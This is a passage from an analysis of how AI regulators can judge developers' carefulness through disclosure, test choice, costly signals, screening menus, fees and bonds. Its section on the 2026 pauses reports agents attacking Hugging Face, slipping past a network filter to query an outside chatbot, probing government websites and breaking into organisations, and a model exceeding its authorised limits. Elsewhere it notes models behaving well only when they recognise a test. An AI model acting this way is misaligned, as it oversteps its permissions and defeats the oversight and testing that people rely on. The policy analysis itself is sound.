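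In the safety example, suppose that 25 of 100 developers have not run the test and that the regulator does not know which. The cut-off for publishing is then 33. Of the 75 that ran the test, the 25 with scores below 33 stay silent, and their average is about 17. The 25 that did not run the test would average 50, like the population as a whole. Together these 50 silent developers average 33, so a developer at the cut-off gains nothing by publishing. Developers with bad results benefit from being mistaken for untested developers, who get a lower rating than they deserve. If only 4 of 100 had not run the test, the cut-off would fall to about 17.

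The doubt can shrink even if the regulator does nothing. A developer without a score could run the test privately, publish a good result and hide a bad one. In the example with 25 such developers, this would raise its expected rating from 33 to about 56. If testing were free, all of them would run the test and the unravelling would resume. The doubt therefore lasts longest for tests that are expensive or that many developers lack the skills to run. A regulator can end the doubt by making the test compulsory or by requiring developers to state whether they have run it.

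Secrets are harder to deal with because companies may have reason to hide good results. In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, Dye defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the company's cash flows, and uses the concept to explain why managers disclose selectively. Smith adds that the effect depends on what the news means for competitors. A company gladly publishes news that it has cut its own costs, because this may discourage rivals, but news of high demand for a product they all sell may attract more rivals. In a model by Wagenhofer that Smith cites, companies may disclose only moderately good news, hiding bad news from investors and the best news from competitors.

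A developer with an excellent method for stopping misuse may keep quiet about it so that rivals can't copy it or attackers can't study it. A regulator that always assumed the worst about silence could therefore penalise the best developers along with the worst. Confidential reporting can separate the two. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. If the regulator can receive sensitive details in confidence and keep them secure, the need for secrecy is still a reason to withhold them from the public, but not from the regulator.

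### Late and missing safety reports

In September 2025, *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported civil society groups' concern that Google DeepMind was failing to keep its public commitments on safety testing and transparency by releasing new models in a novel way. No rulebook obliged developers to share their models for evaluation, Hersey wrote, but the companies had made the commitments publicly the year before. This does not establish a breach, but it shows why the definition of a release matters. If a developer owes a safety report only when it releases a model, it can give thousands of people access, call that a preview and maintain that the report is not yet due.

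A regulator can judge such a gap by considering whether any of the obstacles to unravelling explains it. Writing a report costs little compared with the value of a major model, so cost alone is a weak excuse for a large company. Secrecy may justify leaving out details, but usually not the whole report. Doubt about whether the results exist can also protect a silent developer, but it loses most of that protection if it committed to testing before release. Either it ran the tests and is withholding the results, or it did not run them and broke the commitment. Both are more likely for a careless developer than for a careful one, although a careful developer may also miss a deadline because its reviewers need more time.

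How much a missing report should count against a developer depends on how long it has been missing. In an invented example, 100 careful and 100 careless developers each release a model. On the day of release, 30 of the careful developers and 60 of the careless ones have published no report. A regulator should then lower its estimate of the chance that a developer without a report is careful from 50% to 30 in 90, or 33%. Three months later, only 5 of the careful developers but 40 of the careless ones still have no report, and the chance falls to 5 in 45, or 11%. A report published after the release can improve the regulator's opinion of the developer, but it comes too late to inform a decision about the release.

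A developer that says nothing publicly may still have shared information privately. Hersey wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all continued to share models with government testing bodies in the United States and Britain. A regulator with access to those bodies' findings may have less reason for suspicion than the public does. A company that signed the Seoul commitments but has no model near the frontier may also have few dangerous capabilities to test for, so its failure to publish a safety framework is weaker evidence of carelessness than a leading developer's would be. Some scoring schemes ignore such differences between companies and count missing documentation as zero.

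Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, and do so more often than these theories can explain. The reasons he gives include a wish to appear forthcoming and the fear of lawsuits over news that comes out late.

### Choosing the test

A developer that publishes every result truthfully can still influence the regulator by choosing what to measure. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants every defendant convicted. By law he must report everything his investigation finds, but he chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask expert witnesses.

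In a similar example, a developer takes the prosecutor's place. Of 100 models, 30 are safe, but neither the developer nor the regulator knows which. The regulator permits a release if the model has at least a 50% chance of being safe. In the earlier formula, L/(B + L), this threshold means that an unsafe release does as much harm as a safe one does good. The regulator refuses all 100 models if there is no test and permits the 30 safe ones if there is a perfect test.

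The developer can do better with a test that passes all 30 safe models and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. Half of the 60 models that pass are safe, so the regulator permits them all. The regulator knows exactly how lenient the test is and why the developer chose it, but permitting a model that passes is still no worse than refusing it. If the regulator would refuse when the two options are equally good, the developer could make the test slightly stricter and win approval almost as often.

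Bayes' rule allows this because it requires only that the regulator's estimates average to the prior. Here 60% of models get an estimate of 50% and 40% get an estimate of zero, so the average is the prior of 30%. The developer wastes no good evidence, because models that fail are certainly unsafe and those that pass only just reach the threshold.

On average, this test leaves the regulator no better off than refusing every model, because the loss from 30 unsafe releases cancels the gain of 30B from 30 safe ones. A higher threshold makes the developer choose a stricter test. When L is nine times B, the threshold is 90%, and only about 3 unsafe models can pass alongside the 30 safe ones. The developer then gets approval 33% of the time, and the regulator's average gain is still zero. If the regulator initially put the chance that a model is safe at 60% and its threshold were 50%, it would approve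 without a test, and the developer would have no reason to run one.

AI developers have many ways to make a safety test easier to pass. They can limit the time a model gets for a task, leave out tools that a real attacker would have, or stop after a few attempts to get past the safeguards. Many unsafe models pass under these conditions, along with the safe ones. A developer can describe every condition accurately and still benefit from having chosen them.

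Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender cannot hide or distort a result and knows no more than the receiver when it chooses the test. Both assumptions may fail for AI. A developer that doesn't have to report every result can run several tests and publish only the best one. And a developer that suspects its model is unsafe may choose a different test from one that is confident its model is safe, so a regulator should ask which test a confident developer would have chosen.

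If every safe model passes a test and each unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing, then of the 100 models, 30 safe and 14 unsafe ones pass. A pass therefore raises the chance of safety from 30% to 68%, above the 50% threshold. If the developer runs five independent versions of the test and publishes only one pass, an unsafe model has a 67% chance of passing at least one. About 47 unsafe models would then have a pass to publish, and the chance that a model with a published pass is safe would be only 39%. A regulator that believed the published test was the only one would permit releases that it ought to refuse.

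Registration prevents developers from reporting only the tests they pass. The developer files a description of each test with the regulator before running it, including how it will count a pass, and must then report every result. If it passed one test out of five, the regulator would see all five results instead of a single success. But the developer could still register an easy test and win approval 60% of the time, as before. It could also try tests informally and register only those it expects to pass, so the regulator needs some record of earlier runs.

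The regulator gains more by choosing the tests itself, even if they are imperfect. If its test wrongly fails 10% of safe models and wrongly passes 10% of unsafe ones, 27 of the 30 safe models and 7 of the 70 unsafe ones pass, so a model that passes has a 79% chance of being safe. With B and L equal, the regulator gains 20B per 100 models, compared with nothing when the developer designs the test. To keep that advantage, it needs staff who understand the models, and it must keep the questions secret until the test begins, or developers will train their models to pass. It should also consider how its standard of evidence affects who applies. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) shows for drug trials that a lower standard encourages companies to seek approval for less promising products, and that approval tests with fees can reduce this problem.

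### Claims with no hard evidence behind them

When a developer makes a claim without evidence, the regulator has to consider what the developer gains from being believed. If a developer would want permission whether or not its model was safe, its assurance that the model is safe should not change the regulator's estimate of how safe it is. The regulator has better reason to believe the same developer when it warns that one safeguard often fails and asks for more time to repair it, because a developer that wants permission would not invent a problem that delays its launch. OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power was more like the assurance of safety, since it could attract researchers and goodwill whether or not the company meant to keep it.

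The regulator should also ask whether the developer could have supplied evidence. OpenAI could have shown a regulator its records of how it allocated chips. If it refused a confidential request for them, the regulator could treat the refusal as a bad sign, whatever the company said about its commitment. No available test could prove that a model has no hidden misalignment, so the regulator can't infer from a lack of proof whether the developer is careful. It would learn more from finding that the developer had no record of searching for misalignment.

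The regulator's default affects how many claims arrive without evidence. If it permits releases unless it finds a reason to refuse, a developer whose model it already thinks is probably safe enough can only lose by commissioning a test. If it refuses releases until someone shows that the model is safe enough, the developer has a reason to test, but also a reason to choose an easy test. Neither default can produce a test result for a promise to pause in circumstances that have not yet arisen. The regulator has no reason to think such a promise makes a pause more likely unless a developer that did not intend to keep it would lose something by making it.

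## Costly signals: when sacrifice shows that a developer is careful

A developer can try to back up a promise that nobody can check by giving something up, for instance by delaying a profitable release. Such a sacrifice is a costly signal if a careless developer would find it too expensive to copy, which makes it evidence that the developer is careful. The economist Michael Spence set out the theory in 1973, using education as his example. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but they can see a degree. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) points out that Spence assumed education adds nothing to productivity. Employers still have a reason to pay graduates more if able people find a degree easier to earn.

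### How long a delay has to be

Suppose that being trusted is worth $600 million to any developer, because the regulator permits a trusted developer's release. Each month of delay costs a careful developer $50 million and a careless one $100 million. If the regulator trusts every developer that waits t months, a careful developer gains by waiting as long as

600 − 50t > 0, so t < 12

and a careless developer loses by copying it if

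600 − 100t < 0, so t > 6

Any delay between 6 and 12 months therefore separates the two types. At eight months, a careful developer gives up $400 million for trust worth $600 million. A careless one would have to give up $800 million, so it doesn't wait.

Now suppose that a month's delay costs careful and careless developers the same $50 million. Both will wait if the regulator asks for less than 12 months, and neither will if it asks for more. At exactly 12 months both are indifferent, so no length of delay separates them. If a month's delay cost both $500 million, the regulator would still learn nothing from their choices. The size of the sacrifice matters only if delay costs the two types different amounts.

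A delay may cost a careful developer less than a careless one because the careful developer uses the time to repair faults. For example, if each month of delay costs any developer $100 million in sales, a careful one that repairs faults that would later have cost it $50 million loses only $50 million overall. A careless developer with no team looking for faults loses the full $100 million. But a delay can cost the careless developer less if its model is unfinished, since it then loses almost nothing by announcing one. A regulator should therefore find out how close the model was to release.

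Trust may also be worth more to a careless developer, because permission lets it profit from a model it skimped on. If trust is worth $1.2 billion to the careless developer and $600 million to the careful one, both will wait up to 12 months, so again no length of delay shows the regulator which one is careful.

Suppose the monthly cost of delay varies within each type, spread evenly from $25 million to $75 million among careful developers and from $50 million to $150 million among careless ones, and that trust is worth $600 million to every developer. A developer then waits t months only if its monthly cost is below $600 million/t. The last column assumes that the regulator initially sees a 50% chance that the developer is careful.

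| Delay required | Careful developers who wait | Careless developers who wait | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a developer who waits is careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 100% | 50% | 2 | 67% |
| 8 months | 100% | 25% | 4 | 80% |
| 10 months | 70% | 10% | 7 | 88% |
| 12 months | 50% | 0% | no limit | 100% |

A regulator that needs to be 90% sure that a developer is careful would have to ask it to wait about ten and a half months. More than a third of the careful developers would refuse to wait that long, and the regulator would estimate only a 28% chance that a developer who refused is careful.

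### Four kinds of cost

Delay is only one of the costs a developer can accept to make its claims credible. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the theory to AI using four kinds of cost that the political scientist Quek had distinguished. Quek started from two kinds that James Fearon had described in 1997 in work on threats between states. Fearon's two kinds differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining those two properties in every possible way gives four kinds. The examples in the table are CSET's.

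| | The sender pays whatever it does later | The final cost depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| **The sender pays now** | Sunk cost: large investments in facilities for testing AI | Reducible cost: investment in models whose workings people can interpret |
| **The sender pays later** | Instalment cost: continued accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres | Tied hands: a public commitment to test and evaluate models |

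To show that a developer is careful, a sunk cost has to meet Spence's condition. A $300 million test facility costs careful and careless developers the same to build, so building one shows care only if careful developers expect to get more use out of it.

Instalment costs add the risk that the sender stops paying. OpenAI made this kind of promise when it pledged 20% of its computing power over four years to a team that lasted ten months. Quek observes that a sender that can stop may also need to tie its hands, for example by accepting a penalty for missed payments. Quek's experiments also suggest that people give less weight to future costs than to costs already paid.

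A developer ties its hands when it makes a promise that it would lose something by breaking. It loses nothing if it keeps its word. A developer that plans to break the promise has no reason to make it if the loss would be greater than the value of being trusted, which is $600 million in this example. Often the developer risks only its reputation.

A reducible cost is one that a sender pays upfront and partly recovers by keeping its word. Quek's examples include a government that builds bomb shelters. The shelters are expensive, but they would reduce the country's losses in a war, so they make its threat to fight more believable. A developer that promises to pause if a model proves dangerous could pay in advance to keep an older model ready for its customers. A pause would then cost it less, which makes the promise easier to believe.

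A refundable deposit is also a reducible cost. If a developer deposits $700 million for a year and gets it back only by keeping its promise, a careful developer loses just the interest, about $35 million at 5%. A careless one that means to break the promise would lose $700 million to gain trust worth $600 million. The deposit is far cheaper for the careful developer than a delay of more than six months, which costs it over $300 million. But a deposit works only if someone can prove that the developer broke its promise. It could secure a promise not to release a model before March, but not Anthropic's statement that it "would strongly consider pausing". Regulators can still learn something from a delay when no court could enforce the developer's promises.

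Quek tested how people respond to the four kinds of cost in experiments with 1,707 American adults. Each participant read that one country had threatened another with war over territory, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely the first country was to carry out the threat. With a sunk cost, the average rating was 3.42 when the threat cost nothing, 2.99 when it cost 2 on a scale of 10, and 4.27 when it cost 10. Tied hands and instalment costs showed the same pattern, in which a small cost was no more convincing than none, though for instalments even the highest cost was not clearly more convincing than none. Only reducible costs raised the rating at each step, from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95.

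Some of that rise reflects a low starting point. At a cost of zero, a threat with reducible costs scored 3.11 and one with tied-hands costs scored 4.45. At the highest cost, the two kinds scored almost the same. The experiments measured whether people believed a signal, not whether they were right to believe it, and they concerned threats of war between imaginary countries. Their most useful lesson for developers is that a token sacrifice may not make them more credible.

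### Two early releases

In one case study, CSET compares how OpenAI and Anthropic released their early chatbots. OpenAI published a system card on the model's risks with GPT-4 in March 2023. Researchers received it well, but OpenAI had launched ChatGPT four months earlier, and competitors had hurried to catch up. Google had created a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster. CSET concludes that the ChatGPT launch overshadowed the card as a sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety.

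Anthropic, by contrast, held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. The case study treats the revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost and concludes that the delay made Anthropic's safety commitments more credible.

Spence's condition supports that ranking. A careless developer could write a system card for a tiny fraction of what it spends on a model, but it would be reluctant to keep a finished product off the market. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports Amodei's view that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI by delaying Claude, but he made that judgement after ChatGPT's success. A sacrifice shows only what a developer was willing to lose when it made the decision. In 2022 even OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a "research preview", so Anthropic may have expected to lose much less than it did. A regulator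 also could not have counted the delay in Anthropic's favour unless it knew at the time that Claude was ready.

CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about the costs of signals differently than governments do. OpenAI did not intend the launch of ChatGPT as a statement about safety, for example, but it gave observers evidence of how the company weighed speed against caution.

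### Why reassurance is expensive even for honest senders

In theory, an honest sender need not sacrifice anything to send a credible signal, as long as a dishonest sender would have to sacrifice a lot to send it. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) argues that states find such signals more easily when they make threats than when they want to reassure. A state that is willing to fight can often show it in ways that would harm only a state that is bluffing. But a peaceful state that disarms to show its good intentions becomes more vulnerable to attack. Peaceful states therefore hesitate to disarm, which makes it easier for hostile states to pass for peaceful ones.

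Yoder writes about states, but competition puts developers in a similar position. A developer that pauses risks losing ground to rivals that continue. Suppose this risk adds $50 million a month to the cost of delay for both types in the first example. A month's delay then costs a careful developer $100 million and a careless one $150 million, so only delays between 4 and 6 months separate them. If competition adds $200 million a month, the range shrinks to between 2 and 2.4 months. The two types' monthly costs still differ by $50 million, but that is now small compared with what each loses. A regulator that did not know the costs exactly could easily miss such a narrow range. It should also be slower to treat a refusal to pause as a sign of carelessness in a close race, because careful developers would often refuse too.

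In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the harder problem of how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Rivals that feared this might attack first, so both a peaceful and an aggressive United States would want to reassure them. An aggressive one would have more to gain, because avoiding an attack would also give it the chance to dominate. It would therefore accept any sunk or instalment cost that a peaceful one would accept. Similarly, the careless developer in the delay example was also willing to delay when trust was worth $1.2 billion to it.

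Tied hands would work only if the penalty for breaking the promise outweighed the benefits of domination. Patell and Guest doubt that public opinion could impose such a penalty, since voters may not punish leaders for breaking promises to adversaries, and a dominant country would need little from other states. They find reducible costs more promising, such as assets in escrow that the United States would forfeit if it broke its promise. But the assets would have to be enormous, and governments have little experience with such arrangements.

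They also discuss steps that would make abuse impossible instead of expensive, such as building AI systems without the dangerous capabilities. Rivals would then have to confirm that the known systems lacked those capabilities and that no secret systems existed. A regulator would also struggle to check the known systems, since tests cannot prove that a model lacks a capability.

A signal that is honest when a country sends it can still be a poor guide to what the country does later, for two further reasons. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a country's behaviour while others can still restrain it may reveal little about what it would do once they cannot. The second, the type shift problem, is that leaders change and so do their aims.

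Patell and Guest's argument is about states, and some of it applies only weakly to companies. They discuss companies mainly to explain why they focus on the government even though companies are building the technology. A developer with a very successful model still depends on courts, customers and chip suppliers, so it can be hurt by a penalty that might not hurt a dominant state. Type shift applies more directly, because companies also change leaders and strategies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a Future of Life Institute report that found the largest AI companies had weakened key commitments.

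Patell and Guest are more optimistic about reassuring rivals that are unsure whether domination is possible or whether the United States wants it. Reassurance then only has to keep those rivals from becoming worried enough to attack, and several imperfect measures together might be enough. A regulator with a 90% threshold likewise does not need certainty.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, in several cases after their own AI agents had done something alarming. A pause is weaker evidence that a developer is careful when it follows a serious incident, because even a careless company wants to avoid lawsuits and regain control of its systems. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 20% of careful developers and 2% of careless ones would pause in a month without an incident. A pause then has a likelihood ratio of 10. After a serious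 incident, perhaps 95% of careful developers and 80% of careless ones would pause. The ratio falls to about 1.2, and a regulator that had thought a developer 50% likely to be careful would raise that estimate only to 54%. If the developer did not pause, the estimate would drop to 20%. This suggests looking at what a developer does beyond the response that almost any company would make.

OpenAI's first long pause came after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of preparing the model GPT-6 Astra for release, adds that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Even a careless developer would have had strong reasons to pause after such an incident. The financial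 cost is unknown, but the delay was short, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Outsiders could see the release date, but not which training runs had stopped or whether OpenAI had used the idle chips for other work it wanted to do.

The September pause was broader. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would also pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they worked with tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

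A careless developer might well have stopped the affected run, but it would have had less reason to stop the others. The wider pause is therefore better evidence of care than the one in August, although the government websites gave OpenAI another reason to act. The size of the sacrifice depends on how long the pause lasted and how many exceptions OpenAI made. An outsider would need access to computing records to check either.

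On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave up whatever the new model would have earned beyond the sales of GPT-6 Astra, which could be a great deal. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, so even a careless company might hold it back to avoid angering customers. Anyone can check whether a model is publicly available, but it is much harder to check whether OpenAI would really have released this one in October, or whether staff kept using it inside the company, where a model that oversteps its limits can still do harm.

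Anthropic's summer pause also followed incidents. At the end of July, the company disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it wrote that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most developers would have stopped the tests that had gone wrong. Pausing some training went further, but Anthropic chose which environments counted as risky, and outsiders had only its own description. Halting evaluations also has a drawback as a signal, because it stops them from producing new evidence about the models.

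In November, Anthropic announced that it would postpone its next training run until January. This could be stronger evidence, because the delay applies to a whole new model and two months is a long time in a close race. But if Anthropic was still waiting for chips or data, it gave up little by delaying, and a careless developer in the same position could have made the same announcement. Purchase records and internal schedules from before the decision would help show whether Anthropic was otherwise ready to start. Yoder describes a similar difficulty among states, whose rivals often cannot tell which of several issues motivated a cooperative act.

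A restricted release is even harder to interpret. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, reports that in April Anthropic judged its model Mythos too dangerous for the public because it could find thousands of unpatched security holes, and gave access to about forty companies instead. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else, but it could still earn money from large customers. Calling a model too dangerous for the public also advertises how capable it is, so a careless developer might do the same for the publicity.

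### Objections to relying on sacrifice

Spence's condition can hold however rich a developer is, because even a company with $10 billion in the bank loses by spending $800 million on trust worth $600 million. But differences in size can still make a signal misleading. A small, careful developer with $200 million in reserve can survive only four months of delay at $50 million a month, so it fails any test that requires a longer delay, even if a larger developer passes. And if trust is worth $6 billion to a large, careless developer and delay costs it $100 million a month, it gains by copying any delay shorter than five years. A regulator should therefore judge a sacrifice against what the developer stood to gain, rather than require the same sum from everyone.

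Signals can also displace useful safety work. The $300 million that a careful developer loses in a six-month delay would pay 600 safety researchers for a year at $500,000 each. Regulators can reduce this waste by giving credit for sacrifices that also make models safer. In the first example, delay was cheaper for careful developers because they used the time for repairs. But developers may then favour safety work that outsiders can see. A company could move engineers from monitoring its models to writing reports about them, which would make the company look more careful while making its models less safe.

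AI may make written work a weaker signal. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) start from the idea that job applications and business pitches are often informative because good ones take knowledge and effort that not everyone has. Generative AI makes impressive ones easier to produce. In their model, evaluators can then make more mistakes or fewer, depending on whether AI changes the work of experts or non-experts more. The same would apply to safety frameworks. If a careless developer can use a chatbot to write a framework as detailed as one that took a careful developer's staff months, regulators can no longer use that detail to tell the two apart. But the difference could grow if careful developers use the same tools to produce analyses that careless ones still cannot match.

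A more basic objection comes from Rosenstock (2023), who argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that asking how to make commitments credible may be the wrong question. Every developer wants the benefits of making a commitment without the burden of keeping it, and outsiders cannot detect intentions. Rosenstock suggests judging a company's trustworthiness from a wider range of conduct, including ordinary business activity that it does not intend as a signal.

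Some of that conduct is hard to fake. Rosenstock's example is a gazelle that leaps high when it sees a predator, which a weak gazelle cannot do. Harmless frogs, however, can copy the bright colours of poisonous ones. A developer's written values are also easy to copy, but a record of how quickly it repaired faults over several years, most of them before anyone asked, is harder to fake.

Spence's condition must still hold when regulators judge ordinary conduct. Rosenstock treats cost and difficulty of faking as two views of the same thing, since a signal that a careless developer cannot fake is one that would be impossibly costly for it to send. Ordinary conduct, like a written claim, also becomes less informative once regulators reward it. If quick repairs earn a faster permit, developers may log trivial faults in order to close them quickly. Rosenstock compares this to a colonial bounty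 on dead cobras that led people to breed the snakes. The paper is conceptual and does not test whether judging ordinary conduct works better than asking for commitments.

A regulator could make such gaming harder by using many kinds of evidence and relying on records from before it announced what would count. But it cannot keep its criteria secret for long, because developers it refuses will want to know why.

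## Screening: rules that lead developers to reveal what they know

In screening, the regulator moves first by offering a choice of terms for releasing a model, designed so that careful and careless developers will want different ones. It can then learn from a developer's choice without having to believe anything the developer says. In signaling, the developer moves first, choosing its own sacrifice and hoping the regulator will interpret it correctly.

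### Menus and what they cost

Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz analysed such menus in 1976 for insurers that cannot tell careful customers from careless ones. An insurer can offer full cover at a high price and partial cover at a low price. Careless customers choose full cover because they are more likely to have an accident and have to pay the part of the bill that partial cover leaves out. Careful customers choose partial cover. They would prefer full cover at a price that matched their low risk, but the insurer cannot offer it without attracting careless customers too.

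A regulator could offer developers a similar choice. Suppose approval is worth $1 billion to any developer, and a careful developer's release has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, compared with 10% for a careless one. A developer may release its model at once and pay $5 billion if harm follows, or first go through six months of supervised testing, which costs it $300 million in lost sales. Immediate release would cost the careful developer $50 million on average and the careless one $500 million, so the careful developer skips the testing and the careless one chooses it. Any payment between $3 billion and $30 billion would lead to the same choices. The careless developer can still enter the market, but the regulator learns from its choice which model needs examining.

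The regulator can ask developers for their type and attach terms to each answer that make the true one the most profitable. According to a theorem called the revelation principle, more elaborate procedures could not achieve anything more.

However, a regulator usually has to give a firm something in return for the truth. In 1982 David Baron and Roger Myerson studied a government that regulates a monopolist without knowing its costs. A firm with low costs can pretend they are high, so the government has to let it keep at least as much profit as it could make by pretending. Economists call this profit an information rent.

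Suppose a government pays a developer to run safety tests, which cost an efficient developer $2 million each and an inefficient one $3 million. If the government offers $300 million for 100 tests, either type would accept, and an efficient developer would make $100 million. The government could instead offer a choice between 60 tests for $180 million and 100 tests for slightly more than $260 million. An inefficient developer would take the smaller contract and break even. An efficient one would make $60 million on the smaller contract and slightly more on the larger, so it would take the larger.

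The menu cuts the information rent from $100 million to about $60 million, but an inefficient developer now runs 40 fewer tests. If each test is worth $3.5 million to the public, the public loses $20 million more in value than the government saves by not paying for those tests. When the two kinds of developer are equally common, the reduction in rent outweighs this loss. The government could eliminate the rent only by giving up all tests from inefficient developers.

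### Approval by statistical test

A test can separate careful developers from careless ones if the careless ones are less likely to pass. Bates and colleagues give the example of a drug company that knows whether its drug is effective and can pay $10 million for a trial. Ineffective drugs pass 5% of the time and effective ones 80% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug can expect only $5 million from a $10 million trial, so it doesn't apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company can expect $50 million and will apply. With twenty ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective, although the trial has not changed. The regulator could deter these companies again by tightening the standard until ineffective drugs passed only 0.5% of the time.

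For an AI model, let R be the value of approval and α the probability that a careless developer passes the test. An application is worth αR to that developer on average, so it stays away if

fee ≥ αR

With R at $2 billion and α at 5%, the fee has to be at least $100 million. A careful developer that passes 80% of the time expects $1.6 billion from applying, or $1.5 billion after the fee. The cost of taking the test counts towards the fee. If the test costs $30 million and the law allows no further charge, the regulator has to make the test strict enough to bring α down to 1.5%.

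A standard that deters bluffing today may stop doing so as approval becomes more valuable. Bates and colleagues estimated a company's average profit from putting a placebo through simplified versions of the American drug approval rules, with trials costing $50 million. When the rules require two successful trials, a placebo has a 0.0625% chance of approval. The company would lose about $44 million on average if approval were worth $10 billion, but would gain about $13 million if it were worth $100 billion. If the rules required only one success in two trials, the company would gain an average of $444 million even when approval was worth $10 billion. An AI regulator that kept the same test and fee while models became more valuable would likewise attract more applications from careless developers.

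A test can also be stricter than it needs to be. If approval is worth only five times the cost of applying, a careless developer stays away even when its chance of passing is 20%. A regulator that lowered that chance to 5% would reject more good models without deterring any more careless developers.

A regulator can set the fee this way without a prior estimate of how many AI developers are careful, which is useful because nobody has measured that. Bates and colleagues prove that an approval rule gives the best guaranteed result exactly when no company with an ineffective product can expect to profit from applying. Under any other rule, the regulator could do badly if nearly all applicants were bluffing. A regulator with a reliable estimate might do better with a looser rule. A high fee can discourage good applicants that dislike risk.

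The proof assumes that companies know the quality of their own products and cannot secretly influence the results.

### When the regulator sees only a model's answers

Singh and colleagues, who also showed how developers can beat a checklist by mixing models, extend this approach to AI. Their regulator charges an entry fee and offers a menu of licences, each of which caps what a developer may earn for given test results. The regulator aims to set these terms so that a developer that breaks the rules cannot expect to recover its fee under any licence, while one that follows them can expect a profit under at least one.

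The central theorem is that a suitable menu exists if and only if the set of forbidden behaviours is convex and closed. Convex means that any mixture of forbidden behaviours is also forbidden, a condition that checklists usually fail. Closed means that the set includes its own boundary, so a model exactly at the limit fails. A requirement that a model answer safely more than 90% of the time meets both conditions, because mixing two models that each score 90% or less cannot produce an average above 90%. A minimum score for a model's worst group of users does not meet both, so Singh and colleagues suggest using a weighted average across groups, although good results for one group can then hide bad results for another.

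One kind of licence works like a series of bets. It starts at the value of the entry fee, say $100 million, and its value changes with each test question. With a required safety rate of 90%, a safe answer might raise the value by 10% and an unsafe one cut it by 90%. For a model that answers safely exactly 90% of the time, the average change is

0.9 × 10% − 0.1 × 90% = 0

so its developer cannot expect to earn more than the fee, however many questions the regulator asks. A model that is safe 80% of the time loses 10% per question on average, while one that is safe 99% of the time gains 9% until the licence reaches a cap. Developers may choose smaller bets, which lets them survive an occasional unsafe answer but slows the licence's growth.

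Singh and colleagues tested another version of the idea on software that classifies birds as land or water species. The rules forbade relying on the background of the photograph, which one model often did. That model never earned back its licence fee of 15, while the licence of a second model, trained to avoid the shortcut, grew to the cap of 250 units. But the researchers could define the forbidden behaviour because they had trained a model that showed it. There is no agreed example of hidden misalignment in a frontier model from which to write such a rule.

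The theorem also assumes that developers know how their models behave and that they apply only if they expect a profit. It requires the test questions to be a fair sample of the conditions the regulator cares about.

### Bonds in place of tests

A fee can't separate careful developers from careless ones if both pass the test equally often. Suppose that models recognise the test and behave well during it, so that 80% of both groups pass. Every developer then expects $1.6 billion from applying, and any fee either attracts both groups or deters both. If the regulator knows only that α lies between 5% and 80%, it must charge $1.6 billion to be certain of deterring careless developers, which leaves careful developers with no gain. There is also no test for a promise about what a developer will do next year.

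The regulator can instead make the terms depend on what happens after release. It could require a bond, a sum that the developer forfeits if its model causes serious harm. Let approval again be worth $1 billion, with a 1% chance of harm from a careful developer and 10% from a careless one. If D is the bond in billions of dollars, the careful developer applies if

1 − 0.01D > 0, so D < 100

and the careless one stays away if

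1 − 0.10D < 0, so D > 10

A bond between $10 billion and $100 billion therefore attracts only careful developers. With a $20 billion bond, on average, a careful developer would gain $800 million and a careless one would lose $1 billion. The regulator learns which type it faces when the developer accepts or declines the bond, before any harm occurs.

Developers also lose the interest they could have earned on the bond. If depositing it for a year costs 5% in interest, the careful developer's average cost rises from 1% of the bond to 6%, and the careless developer's from 10% to 15%. The range of bond sizes that separates them shrinks to between about $6.7 billion and $16.7 billion. Many careful developers could not raise even the lower amount.

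A regulator could instead let developers promise to pay later, but a company with $5 billion in assets cannot lose more than $5 billion. A careless developer of that size would face an average loss of only $500 million, so it would apply no matter how much it had promised to pay.

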